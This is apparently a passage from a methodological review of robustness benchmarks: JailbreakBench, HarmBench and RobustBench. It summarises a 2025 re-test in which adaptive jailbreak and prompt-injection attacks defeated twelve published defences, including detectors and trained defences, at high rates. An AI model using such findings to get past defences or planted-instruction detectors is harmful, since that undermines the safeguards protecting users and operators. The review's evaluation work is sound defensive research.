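When Chao and colleagues released their attack prompts, the success rate of GCG on OpenAI's GPT models fell substantially, to about 5%. They suspected that OpenAI had patched the models but did not test whether a patch caused the drop. But their results table lists 47% for GPT-3.5 and 4% for GPT-4, so it isn't clear which models and dates the 5% covers.

Another set of prompts, from a once popular website, worked for 90% of the behaviours on Vicuna but for none on either GPT model. Chao and colleagues again thought the GPT models had probably been patched. But the prompts also failed every time on Llama-2, whose weights are public and fixed. A prompt can therefore fail on a hosted model because the owner has changed the model or because the prompt never worked on it, and only an earlier test of the same model can distinguish the two.

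Archiving prompts makes results on open-weight models easier to reproduce, but it also gives the owners of hosted models the exact prompts to block. If an owner blocks them, the hosted model's score becomes difficult to interpret, because the model looks more robust on the benchmark even though a slightly different prompt might still succeed.

Even open-weight models can behave differently depending on where they are run. When Chao and colleagues ran Vicuna and Llama Guard through a commercial service instead of on their own machines, the attack success rate changed by at most 1 to 3 percentage points. They accept both methods but prefer local runs, and they automatically record the date and method of each evaluation.

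### The 2025 re-test of twelve defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing time.

| Defence | How it works | Target | Success of adaptive attacks |
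|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
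| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Separate detectors | Prompt injection | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Detector with a hidden test phrase | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | Prompt injection | 95% |

Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it wasn't exploiting the scoring. They warn against comparing the defences, because the tests differ. They also chose defences to cover a range of techniques, so the results don't give a failure rate for the whole field. The results still show that a near-zero attack success rate in a designer's own paper is weak evidence for listing a defence.

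The results also weaken HarmBench's reason for concentrating on model-level defences. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign change the model, yet the new attacks defeated them as thoroughly as they did the filters. A fixed set of attacks would therefore not have measured defences reliably even with filters excluded.

Prompt-injection researchers had no common test for their defences, so Nasr and colleagues tested different defences on different benchmarks. One was AgentDojo, in which a language model uses tools to complete a user's tasks and encounters planted instructions. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and a reported 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. A leaderboard that admitted defences based on these attacks would have ranked all three near the top, even though adaptive attacks succeed against each of them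 at least 95% of the time.

Some prompt-injection tests have an advantage over jailbreak tests because they don't need a judge. In the StruQ test, for example, the attacker wins if the model prints a particular phrase, which a simple program can check. A prompt-injection leaderboard could therefore avoid much of the disagreement described above, but it would still need attackers who adapt to each entry.

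The MELON results show why such a leaderboard should also require a public description of each defence. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers had no knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time when they had the paper and the implementation details. A maintainer who accepted a secret defence would have recorded the lower figure.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. In a selected set of cases attempted by both people and the automated search, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The participants' result combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so a typical person may not beat the automated search. The result still suggests that a language-model benchmark should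 let people try out a defence, and Nasr and colleagues ask designers to release their code and make this easy.

### Which benchmarks are still updated

JailbreakBench's main repository last changed on 4 April 2025, according to a record that Ecosyste.ms updated in August 2025. The record doesn't cover any later activity. The attack prompts are in a separate repository, so newer attacks may have been added without changing that date. Defences are submitted through the main repository, where Ecosyste.ms lists only five accounts that had proposed changes, so few outsiders can have submitted one by August 2025.

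The latest news item in the HarmBench README, dated 26 February 2024, announces version 1.0. According to the README, more attacks, models and behaviours were to follow within weeks. SourcePulse's undated page *HarmBench by centerforaisafety* gives the last change only as "1 year ago", so it doesn't show whether the project is still active in 2026.

Other projects still use HarmBench's behaviours, but not always its method. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, version 1.17.0 of HELM Safety, a leaderboard from another Stanford group, covers 81 models. HELM Safety sends each harmful request to the model directly and uses its own judge, whereas the original evaluation wraps the requests in 16 attack methods. A model can refuse nearly every direct request and still fail under attack. The same page marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. Anyone who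 quotes a "HarmBench score" therefore needs to say which test it comes from.

### Substitutes for a checkpoint

Maintainers who can't get a model's weights can make its score easier to check in several ways, the simplest of which is to name a dated version. JailbreakBench lists its hosted models as gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 and gpt-4-0125-preview, so readers know which release each score belongs to. But the version name is only the owner's label. It doesn't prove that the filters around the model have stayed the same, and it doesn't help anyone check the score after the owner withdraws that version.

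If a benchmark stores full prompts and responses, maintainers can correct a judge's mistakes or apply a better judge years later without generating the responses again. Stanford AIMS Lab's *JailbreakBench* keeps 2,001 items from ten models and stores the newer and older judges' decisions separately. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, a collection of original HarmBench results, has roughly 65,000 responses covering about 29 models, 140 behaviours and 16 attack methods, with decisions from two judges.

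A transcript is much better evidence of failure than of robustness, because a genuine harmful response shows that the attack worked at least once, while a file of refusals shows only that those particular prompts failed. Nobody can use the file to try a new attack. A submitter could also edit or leave out responses, and if the model has changed since, the maintainers can't prove the tampering by rerunning the prompts.

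Transcripts are still useful for detecting drift. Maintainers could resend a fixed sample of harmless prompts to a hosted model every month and compare the answers with the stored ones. They would have to allow for some variation, since GPT-4 can give different answers even with a fixed random seed. If the answers changed much more than usual, the maintainers could mark the old score as out of date.

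Open-weight target models are the closest equivalent to RobustBench's checkpoints. If a defence can be added to any model, its designer can demonstrate it on Vicuna or Llama-2, and anyone can attack the same combination later. But the results may not apply to other models. SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of Chao and colleagues' strongest attack to 0% on Llama-2 but only to 68% on Vicuna. A maintainer should therefore require several open-weight models and replace them as they age. A company whose defence exists only inside its own product cannot use this option.

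Maintainers could evaluate such products themselves through private access. Nasr and colleagues tested Model Armor, a proprietary Google detector, and their attacks could use its confidence scores as well as its decisions. Their team included Google DeepMind researchers, and an independent maintainer might not get as much information. The product's owner would also see every test prompt and could train on it, which would undermine a rule against tuning on the test set.

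Private access lets maintainers measure a model independently on a particular day. They can retest a private checkpoint whenever a better attack appears, but retesting through private access requires the owner's continued cooperation. Maintainers could list a model only if its owner agrees to keep the tested version available for a fixed period, such as a year, and to announce any changes. After that period, the score could stay in the table with its date and a note that nobody can check it any longer.

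## What entry rules do to the validity of the ranking

Readers draw several kinds of conclusion from a robustness leaderboard, and an entry rule can support one while undermining another. Readers who want to know how often a listed model fails under attack need a score close to its true robust accuracy. Those choosing between two models need them ranked in the correct order. Those who want to learn which approaches work need a list that represents the field, including the kinds of defence that the rules exclude.

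### Accuracy, order and coverage

A large error in a score doesn't always change the ranking. k-Winners-Take-All has the largest known error on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list. Its AutoAttack score is 11.10 points above its best known robust accuracy, but the correction left it in 94th place because no other model on the list scores between 1.35% and 29.35%. A correction of only 0.04 points, or four images, lowered a WideResNet model in a 2020 paper from 62.80% to 62.76% and put it behind another model with 62.79%.

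Each of RobustBench's rules affects accuracy, order and coverage differently.

| Rule | Accuracy of scores | Order of entries | Coverage of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility restrictions | Improve it, because AutoAttack works better on the remaining models | Improve it for the same reason | Reduce it by excluding whole kinds of defence |
| Public description | Improves it indirectly by helping attackers find weak points | Helps readers see whether two entries are comparable | Leaves out secret methods |
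| Checkpoint | Improves it, because maintainers can rerun the model | Improves it by exposing wrong claims | Leaves out teams that can't share weights |
| Provisional listing | Reduces it, because nobody else can check the score | May put a model too high | Improves it |
| External evaluations | Improve it for the models that people attack | Improve it, but may favour models that nobody has attacked | No direct effect |

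### How close the scores are to true robust accuracy

RobustBench lists one model whose true robust accuracy is known almost exactly, a small five-layer network designed so that its robustness can be proved mathematically. Its certified lower bound is 32.24% and its AutoAttack score is 32.64%, so AutoAttack can have missed adversarial examples for at most 40 of the 10,000 images. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, which makes it a poor guide to larger models. The leaderboard gives no lower bound for any other entry.

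Results from additional attacks provide indirect evidence for the larger models. MultiTargeted lowered the scores of the eleven CIFAR-10 entries whose authors also ran it by a median of only 0.04 points. It aims at each wrong class in turn, as two of AutoAttack's own attacks do, so it isn't a very independent check. The later attack MALT barely changed the score of the leading CIFAR-100 model and lowered that of another model on RobustBench's list by only 0.06 points. The CIFAR-10 model from Madry's group is one of the most frequently attacked defences, and Croce and colleagues found that the three most successful attacks on it were within 0.07 points of one another. If many researchers try different attacks and get almost the same figure, there are probably few adversarial examples left that attacks of this kind could find.

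The scores have also changed very little over time. Of the 44 defences that can be matched between RobustBench's late-2020 and April 2026 tables, 42 have the same score in both. k-Winners-Take-All fell to 7.40%, and one model rose by 0.03 points. The relative order of the 44 defences has not changed.

The scores of the leading models of 2021 have been just as stable. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) shows the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in June 2021, when the first four entries scored 66.56%, 65.87%, 64.58% and 64.20%. All four scores were unchanged in April 2026, although anyone could download the weights and attack the models.

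Since the leaderboard doesn't record unsuccessful attacks, an unchanged score may only mean that nobody tried to lower it. Researchers have little reason to attack a model in 60th place, but they are less likely to have all ignored the leaders of 2021. For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the scores are therefore probably within a few tenths of a point of what current attacks can achieve, though a fundamentally different attack could lower them further.

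The three restrictions exclude many defences that AutoAttack can't test properly, but not all of them. The four CIFAR-10 entries with errors of more than 2 points all have an unusual component that interferes with gradients, yet the maintainers accepted them.

Scores can also be too low, because a mistake in the surrounding code can produce a wrong result even with the right checkpoint. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of robustbench*, an early version of the software omitted a rescaling step from one CIFAR-100 model, which made the model much less accurate. The maintainers fixed this in the next release, three days later.

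### How errors change the order

If RobustBench still ranked CIFAR-10 models by AutoAttack alone, the two MeanSparse entries and the model by Kang and colleagues would all be in the top five, and every model now in the top 16 would have a different rank. By contrast, the twelve corrections of 0.37 points or less changed the order of only one pair of models.

The maintainers haven't always ranked models by the lowest known figure. According to Ecosyste.ms, version 1.1 of the software, from September 2022, included a change to "sort models including external evaluations". In the project's sequence of issues and pull requests, the change came only three numbers after the addition of Kang's model, which would have ranked first on its AutoAttack score and may well have prompted the change. The sorting rule has affected the order at the top as much as the admission rules have.

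An error also changes a model's rank more where scores are close together. The 21 defences from 38th to 58th place lie within 2.06 points of one another, so an error of 2 points could move a model across most of this group. At the top, the same error would move a model by only a few places. Sampling error makes the order of closely scored models even less certain, so a difference of ten places in the middle of the table may mean less than a difference of two at the top.

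### Defences tuned to AutoAttack

AutoAttack is public, so a team can run it on its own models as often as it likes before submitting one. Croce and colleagues call the resulting danger "overadaptation", meaning that new defences may improve more against AutoAttack than against other attacks.

This can happen without any intention to cheat. Suppose a team builds ten versions of a defence, each with a true robust accuracy of 60%, and AutoAttack overestimates each version by a random amount between 0 and 3 points. A version picked at random would score 1.5 points too high on average. If the team submits the version with the best score, the average error rises to about 2.7 points, because the best score belongs to the version that AutoAttack overestimates most. The same selection happens across the field when researchers publish only the methods that do well under AutoAttack.

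Large errors are concentrated near the top, as one would expect from this kind of selection. Three of the five highest AutoAttack scores were more than 2 points too high, compared with one known case among the other 93 defences. But attackers are more likely to examine the leading models, so similar errors lower down may have gone unnoticed. The listings can't show how much each explanation contributes.

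Rerunning the checkpoint doesn't protect against this, so RobustBench relies mainly on external evaluations by volunteers. Maintainers could also keep one strong attack private and run it only on submitted checkpoints, much as HarmBench uses one judge in development and another in the final test, but submitters couldn't reproduce that part of their score.

Croce and colleagues warn that some attacks, too, may already overfit to the two public defences on which researchers usually test them. A leaderboard that adopted such an attack might measure the robustness of those two models accurately but overestimate that of others. AutoAttack is less prone to this problem because Croce and Hein tested it on dozens of models from the start.

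### Detectable attacks and realistic limits

Lorenz and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at the usual limit of 8/255 is "unrealistically strong", because it alters images so much that even simple algorithms detect almost all the altered images. An attacker who used AutoAttack against a system with such a detector would rarely succeed. They therefore consider a ranking based on AutoAttack a poor guide to which models would be safer in practice. They also report that AutoAttack, unlike other methods, becomes less effective as image resolution increases.

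The detection results don't make the scores wrong as measurements of robust accuracy, because RobustBench's threat model has no detector. For the same reason, hiding the changes to an image would not improve AutoAttack's results. An attacker who knew about the detector would search for images that fool both it and the classifier. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues completely defeated a different detector this way. A high detection rate against AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a detector would stop an attacker who has prepared for it.

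Lorenz and colleagues make a stronger argument when they question whether 8/255 is the right limit, since models might rank differently at a smaller limit, where attacks leave less visible traces. RobustBench could address this objection by publishing scores at several limits for each checkpoint. It already has the models, although each additional limit would take about as much computing time as the first.

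The claim about resolution concerns accuracy more directly. If AutoAttack also gets weaker at high resolution on robust models, the ImageNet scores are less reliable than the CIFAR-10 scores, and models that use larger images may have an unfair advantage. The strong evidence above can't settle this because it comes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide.

### Whether the restrictions steer research towards adversarial training

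Croce and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions may bias the leaderboard. Critics can make the stronger claim that researchers choose adversarial training because other methods can't get onto the leaderboard.

The leaderboard has some influence on research. By 2021, Croce and colleagues had cited eight papers that referred to it, three of which used it to identify the best current results. One of these three described that year's leading CIFAR-10 model. The top entries also use very similar methods. In 2021 the best entries were still variants of adversarial training. In April 2026, each of the ten best CIFAR-10 entries was either an adversarially trained network or a system built around one.

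However, adversarial training was dominant before the restrictions existed, so they can't have caused its dominance. It was the only approach in the 2018 survey of broken defences that kept its claimed robustness, and it led the leaderboard in late 2020, when the maintainers had just assembled the table from existing papers.

The rules also admit other training methods, which have done badly. On the April 2026 list, a model from a paper on clustering has 0.00% robust accuracy, and one from a paper on manifold regularisation has 1.35%. Both are near the bottom because AutoAttack breaks them.

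Researchers kept working on the excluded methods, though the restrictions may have discouraged individual teams. Eight of the nine test-time defences that Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined in 2022 are dated 2021 or later, and work on diffusion-based purification expanded after that.

A more direct test would compare two leaderboards that differ only in their restrictions. Something close to this existed in late 2020, when Francesco Croce also maintained an AutoAttack leaderboard. RobustBench was presented as a version of that table with clear restrictions, adaptive evaluations and a Model Zoo. Any change to one table was to appear in the other if the model satisfied the restrictions. The maintainers later stopped updating the AutoAttack leaderboard. Even if they had continued, the comparison would have shown which models the rules excluded, but not which models researchers would have built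 under different rules. RobustBench has had its restrictions since 2020, so no rule change in its history can isolate their effect.

The restrictions reduce coverage, whatever their effect on research. Readers can't learn from the CIFAR-10 table that purification exists or how it fared under suitable attacks. A separate list of excluded defences, with the reason for each exclusion and the best published attack result, would fill this gap without ranking those defences. Dropping the restrictions would not fill the gap, because some benchmarks without them have measured robustness less accurately than the original papers did.

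Coverage is also narrower than the number of entries suggests. The 98 CIFAR-10 defences come from 68 papers or software projects, and 20 papers account for 50 of them. Three papers with overlapping authors supplied 12 entries. RobustBench doesn't limit how many versions of a method one team may submit, so a new method's rank depends partly on how many network sizes other teams have entered.

### Unequal scrutiny of public and private models

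A ranking by best known robust accuracy may favour private models, because outsiders can't run white-box attacks on private checkpoints. This is an inference from the rules, and the listings allow only a rough check of it.

The April 2026 leaderboard doesn't mark private submissions. The closest substitute for such a mark is inclusion in the Model Zoo, which contained 75 of the 98 CIFAR-10 defences according to a May 2026 copy of Croce and colleagues' README.

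| | In the Model Zoo | Not in the Model Zoo |
|---|---|---|
| Defences | 75 | 23 |
| Best known figure below the AutoAttack score | 15 (20%) | 1 (4%) |
| Lower figure from the authors' original evaluation | 12 | 0 |
| Lower figure from another evaluation | 3 (4%) | 1 (4%) |
| Highest place on the leaderboard | 1st | 30th |

The second row is only weak evidence for the inference. Public models have lower best known figures five times as often, but most of those figures come from the models' own authors, who didn't need a public checkpoint. Without those authors' figures, the rates are almost the same. With only four cases in total, the comparison can't rule out a substantial difference in either direction.

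The only correction outside the Model Zoo is for k-Winners-Take-All, and Croce and colleagues ran that attack themselves. This fits the idea that models outside the collection depend on the maintainers for further scrutiny. However, a model missing from the Model Zoo can still have public weights. Madry's group released the CIFAR-10 weights for its adversarially trained model in 2017, but the model isn't in the collection.

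Unequal scrutiny probably has little effect on the top of the current ranking, because the top 29 CIFAR-10 defences are all in the Model Zoo, as are all 38 models on the CIFAR-100 list. None of the 14 lowest-ranked CIFAR-10 defences is in it, but few readers would choose one of them. The problem would become serious if a company submitted a private model that ranked first. Maintainers could then run extra attacks before listing it, since outsiders couldn't do so afterwards.

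### Differences in data, size and limits

Entries can have accurate scores and still not be comparable as tests of a method. In two papers, overlapping teams trained networks of several sizes using images generated by another model. Their RobustBench entries show how much of a score can come from network size.

| Network | With 1 million synthetic images (2021 preprint) | Place | With 100 million synthetic images (NeurIPS 2021 paper) | Place |
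|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-106-16 | 64.58% | 15th | Not listed | |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 17th | 66.10% | 12th |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 60.73% | 29th | 63.38% | 19th |
| PreActResNet-18 | 56.66% | 53rd | 58.50% | 37th |

The four models in the second column come from one paper and were trained with the same amount of synthetic data, but they rank up to 38 places apart. A better training method tested only on a small network could easily rank below a worse one tested on a large network. The leaderboard lists each model's architecture, so readers can compare models of the same size. For instance, the best entry with a plain WideResNet-28-10 scores 67.73% and ranks ninth overall.

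The leaderboard's treatment of extra data is less clear. It has a column for extra data, but synthetic images alone don't count. The top model is marked as not using extra data, although according to a note it used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. There is a reasonable argument for this distinction if the image generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Even so, a reader who selects models "without extra data" will get some that needed far more computation than others. Separate columns for additional real images and the number of synthetic images would show the difference.

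Not all models have used the same limit either. Seven CIFAR-10 entries have a note that they use 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. The best of the seven scores 59.64%, and the next model scores 59.53%. If robust accuracy fell linearly from its value on unaltered images as the limit increased, the smaller limit would raise the first model's score by about 0.36 points, which is more than the 0.11 points between the two. Their order could therefore depend on how the limit was rounded, if the note refers to the limit in the test and not only to the one in training.

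### Whether the ranking survives other conditions

A ranking can be correct for the CIFAR-10 test images and ℓ∞ changes but misleading for other images or attacks. *OODRobustBench* (2024) reports the largest test of this possibility among the studies considered here, with 60,700 adversarial evaluations of 706 robust models. The evaluations covered 23 data shifts, in which the test images differ from the training images in some natural way, and 6 threat-model shifts, in which the models face attacks they weren't trained to withstand.

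Robustness dropped severely under these shifts, so a standard test score overstates how robust a model would be in unfamiliar conditions. But robustness in the standard test had a strong positive linear relationship with robustness under the shifts, so a model that does much better on the standard test will probably also do better in other conditions. The study also predicts that existing training methods are unlikely to reach high robustness under shifts, even if researchers keep improving their standard scores.

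Even when standard scores and scores under a shift correlate strongly across hundreds of models, many closely ranked models can change places. Suppose, for example, that each extra point on the standard test adds 0.6 points under a shift, and that other influences move each model's score under the shift up or down with a standard deviation of 1 point. Two models 10 points apart on the standard test would almost never change places. Models 2 points apart would do so about 20% of the time, and models 0.6 points apart, roughly the gap between the two best CIFAR-10 models, about 40% of the time. The standard ranking would help separate strong models from weak ones, but it would be nearly useless for choosing between first and second place.

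The models' order can also be very different under individual conditions. In the README, Croce and colleagues report testing four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog.

| Model | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy in heavy fog |
|---|---|---|
| Carmon 2019 | 59.53% | 31.1% |
| Rice 2020 | 53.42% | 22.0% |
| Engstrom 2019 | 49.25% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary model with no defence | 0.00% | 74.4% |

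The undefended model did best by far, and the least robust of the three defended models came second. Fog is an unfavourable case, and Croce and colleagues note that adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions in the set, with the undefended model at 73.46% and the leading ℓ∞ model of 2021 at 82.82%. RobustBench's separate leaderboard for corruptions is therefore a better guide than the ℓ∞ leaderboard for someone worried about bad weather.

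The ranking also doesn't measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Croce and colleagues found that the gap between the two averaged 21 points for the ℓ∞ models and was 4 points for an ordinary model. Most of the robust models were underconfident. A simple rescaling of the outputs reduced the difference but didn't remove it.

### A leaderboard without new entries

In April 2026, the newest papers on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards were from 2024. The newest entry on the ImageNet list in the May 2026 README is a preprint from September 2024. Ecosyste.ms lists the last change to the code repository as 31 March 2025 and the latest package release as 11 April 2025, but it last updated this information in September 2025, so the maintainers may have worked on the project since then.

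The scores on a list that lacks newer models are still correct as upper bounds, and its public models are as useful as before for testing new attacks. The missing models also don't make comparisons between old entries less valid.

Under entry rules, readers can no longer assume that the first-placed model is the best available. The "best known" figures may also be out of date, because somebody has to add each new attack result to the table. They are the lowest figures that the maintainers had accepted by their last update. With a date next to each table, readers could see how recent that update was.

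Software changes may gradually make old results harder to reproduce. The maintainers reported pinning the library versions in 2021, but the requirements in a 2025 record of Croce and colleagues' repository specify an exact version of AutoAttack and only minimum versions of PyTorch and torchvision. Someone who installs the benchmark today may therefore get newer libraries than the maintainers used.

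Researchers can still run AutoAttack on a new model and compare their result with the table. But if nobody adds the model to the leaderboard, no maintainer reruns the checkpoint and no warning appears next to the score. Readers then have to rely on the researchers' own evaluation, as they did before the leaderboard existed, although researchers now have a standard attack to run.
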